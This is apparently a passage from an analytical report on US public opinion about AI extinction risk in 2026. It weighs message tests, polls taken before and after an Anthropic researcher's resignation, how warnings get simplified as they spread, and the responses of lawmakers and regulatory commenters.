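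Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages, so it suits the question of which one campaigners should use. It cannot show that the losing message has no effect, because one theme would finish last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Participants also did not actually sign a petition or call a representative. With three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average, as a line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

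According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme that included biological weapons, one of the main frontier risks, did modestly well, so the test counts more against talk of extinction than against talk of frontier risk as a whole.

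A later test suggests that the extinction message had lacked a real example of harm. In August 2026 Engagious (2026), a firm that tests messages, ran focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. It had planned to begin with people's everyday worries about AI and then introduce catastrophic risk, but unexpectedly found that it needed a real example of harm to make catastrophe plausible. The researchers used the Hugging Face break-in, and it "made a real difference". The example also set participants talking about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script had mentioned science fiction. Focus groups are small, and this is one firm's account of its own work, but it fits the idea that people need something concrete to attach a danger to.

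### Polls before September 2026

The 2023 extinction statement, a warning from famous people, did not start a lasting rise in public fear of AI. In April 2023, before the statement, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November, six months after the statement, and the figure was 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. The statement may have slowed the decline.

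The April poll is an imperfect baseline because the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development had already been in the news for weeks. YouGov reported that concern rose again during 2025, more than a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Trippenbach and colleagues also claim that people put AI low on their list of problems, and a poll from early summer 2026 is consistent with this. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Voters worried more about everyday harms. In April, Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported a Fox News poll in which 63% thought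 AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

### Polls after the resignation

Polls published after Coxon's resignation found widespread fear of AI. TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) covers one from Quinnipiac University. For comparison, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll from the previous autumn.

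| Poll | When | What the pollster counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Adults who thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Registered voters who thought extinction from AI likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Adults who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity | 63% |
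| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Adults who feared AI could threaten human survival | Almost three in four |

Differences in the questions are far more likely to account for most of the movement in the table than fear halving over the winter and spring and then more than doubling by mid-September. A person can see a moderate risk of something and still think it unlikely. The 63% total in the Politico poll includes 26% who saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Without them, the total is 37%, made up of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly do so and 20% who saw a significant risk.

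News coverage blurred the poll's findings further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear, although the poll had asked about probability. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but only a quarter gave that answer.

Reuters and Ipsos asked one question in the same words before and after the resignation. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% of adults said in August that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 39% said so in the poll that ended on 20 September. With 1,277 people in the September poll, and assuming about as many in August, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The three-point rise in the cleanest comparison available is therefore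 too small to distinguish from no change, and the question was about AI's impact in general, not about extinction.

Opinion had already moved much further without the resignation. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Even a large, well-measured jump in September would not prove that coverage caused it. The Hugging Face break-in, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown and the bill to ban superintelligence all happened between the June poll and the mid-September ones. People may have reacted to those events, with coverage only informing them, or to their own experience with more capable chatbots. Researchers would need a comparison group that lived through the same weeks without seeing the stories. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of adults said they had followed the news about calls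 for a slowdown. The other 31%, who had not or did not say, make a poor comparison group. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so any greater worry among those who followed the news could have existed before they read it.

The September polls weaken part of the campaigners' argument. In one, 69% of adults had noticed the warning, so it had plainly got past their reluctance to think about death, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, compared with 13% who thought it bad. But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing about political priority and action, which these questions do not measure. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Jain's question about top issues. SmarterArticles makes the sceptical case from everyday behaviour, imagining a reader who hears the warning and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. It cites an October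 2025 poll in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful. But people can find a product useful and still want somebody to regulate its maker.

### What survives of a warning

Experiments and polls measure whether people are more worried, but not what they think the argument is about. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied that question in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, using 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.4 million tweets and 57 interviews held in 2021 and 2023. The interviewees, whom the researchers found through LinkedIn events, worked in AI, mostly in senior or technical posts. The interviews are therefore evidence about people who know more than most newspaper readers and still struggle to keep up.

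Anthis and colleagues found that the interviewees coped by simplifying. Their opinions on how society should use AI mostly fell on a scale from slowing down to speeding up, and those who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its dangers or its benefits. A consultant or manager in their position might want strict liability for harm, public ownership of computing power and faster medical research all at once, a combination that doesn't fit on that scale.

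This is the nearest thing to evidence for the charge of narrowing, and the September polls followed the same pattern. Politico asked whether to pause development, and 48% said yes and 31% said no. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing down was good or bad, and whether safety mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. Few people would have brought up liability or discrimination law in answer to those questions. The pollsters were responding to a debate that company leaders and Coxon had started in those terms, though campaigners for a pause had used the same terms since at least 2023.

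Simplifying can also reverse a warning's effect. When a researcher says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. Yudkowsky has argued for years against building such systems, but Anthis and colleagues point out that Sam Altman has called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Other listeners are put off by the tone. One interviewee said that when he hears "catastrophic" or any big-sounding word, "I switch off completely".

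Anthis and colleagues do not claim to have measured how these simplified versions affect AI development. Their newspaper sample also ends in June 2024, before company leaders began asking for a slowdown.

### Lawmakers

Coverage reached some members of Congress through their constituents. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reports that two days after the resignation, two parents at his daughter's hockey game asked Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey what was going on. Others, including fellow lawmakers, asked him similar questions all week. Gottheimer had already introduced bills to increase oversight of AI, so the news did more to interest others in his views than to shape them.

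Bernie Sanders similarly used the warning, citing Coxon in support of a bill he had already announced. On 16 September Common Dreams reported that another senator, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime were in place. The article led with the Politico poll, which news of the warning had prompted. Stephen Bannon, an ally of President Trump, also called for federal action, but the House was in recess until November.

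A lawmaker can quote a source without having been persuaded by it. Stronger evidence of influence would be a member who reversed position, a new co-sponsor who gave the warning as the reason, or a bill that adopted an insider's definition, as the British government did with the 2023 definition of frontier AI. Nobody appears to have counted whom members named in that autumn's hearings and bills.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Similar surveys of congressional staff from before and after September 2026 would be better evidence than speeches, though they still would not separate the effects of coverage from those of the events themselves.

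Written comments to federal agencies leave a fuller record, because anyone can see which documents a commenter cites. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses these citations to show that business commenters offered less evidence of every type than other groups and relied mostly on websites. More than half of all commenters cited their own work. The study attributes the risk of regulatory capture to a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than to industry as a whole.

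The study acknowledges that this may understate the companies' influence, because industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. An official who has read about a company's safety tests in the newspaper and heard its chief executive testify knows the company's account before reading any of the comments.
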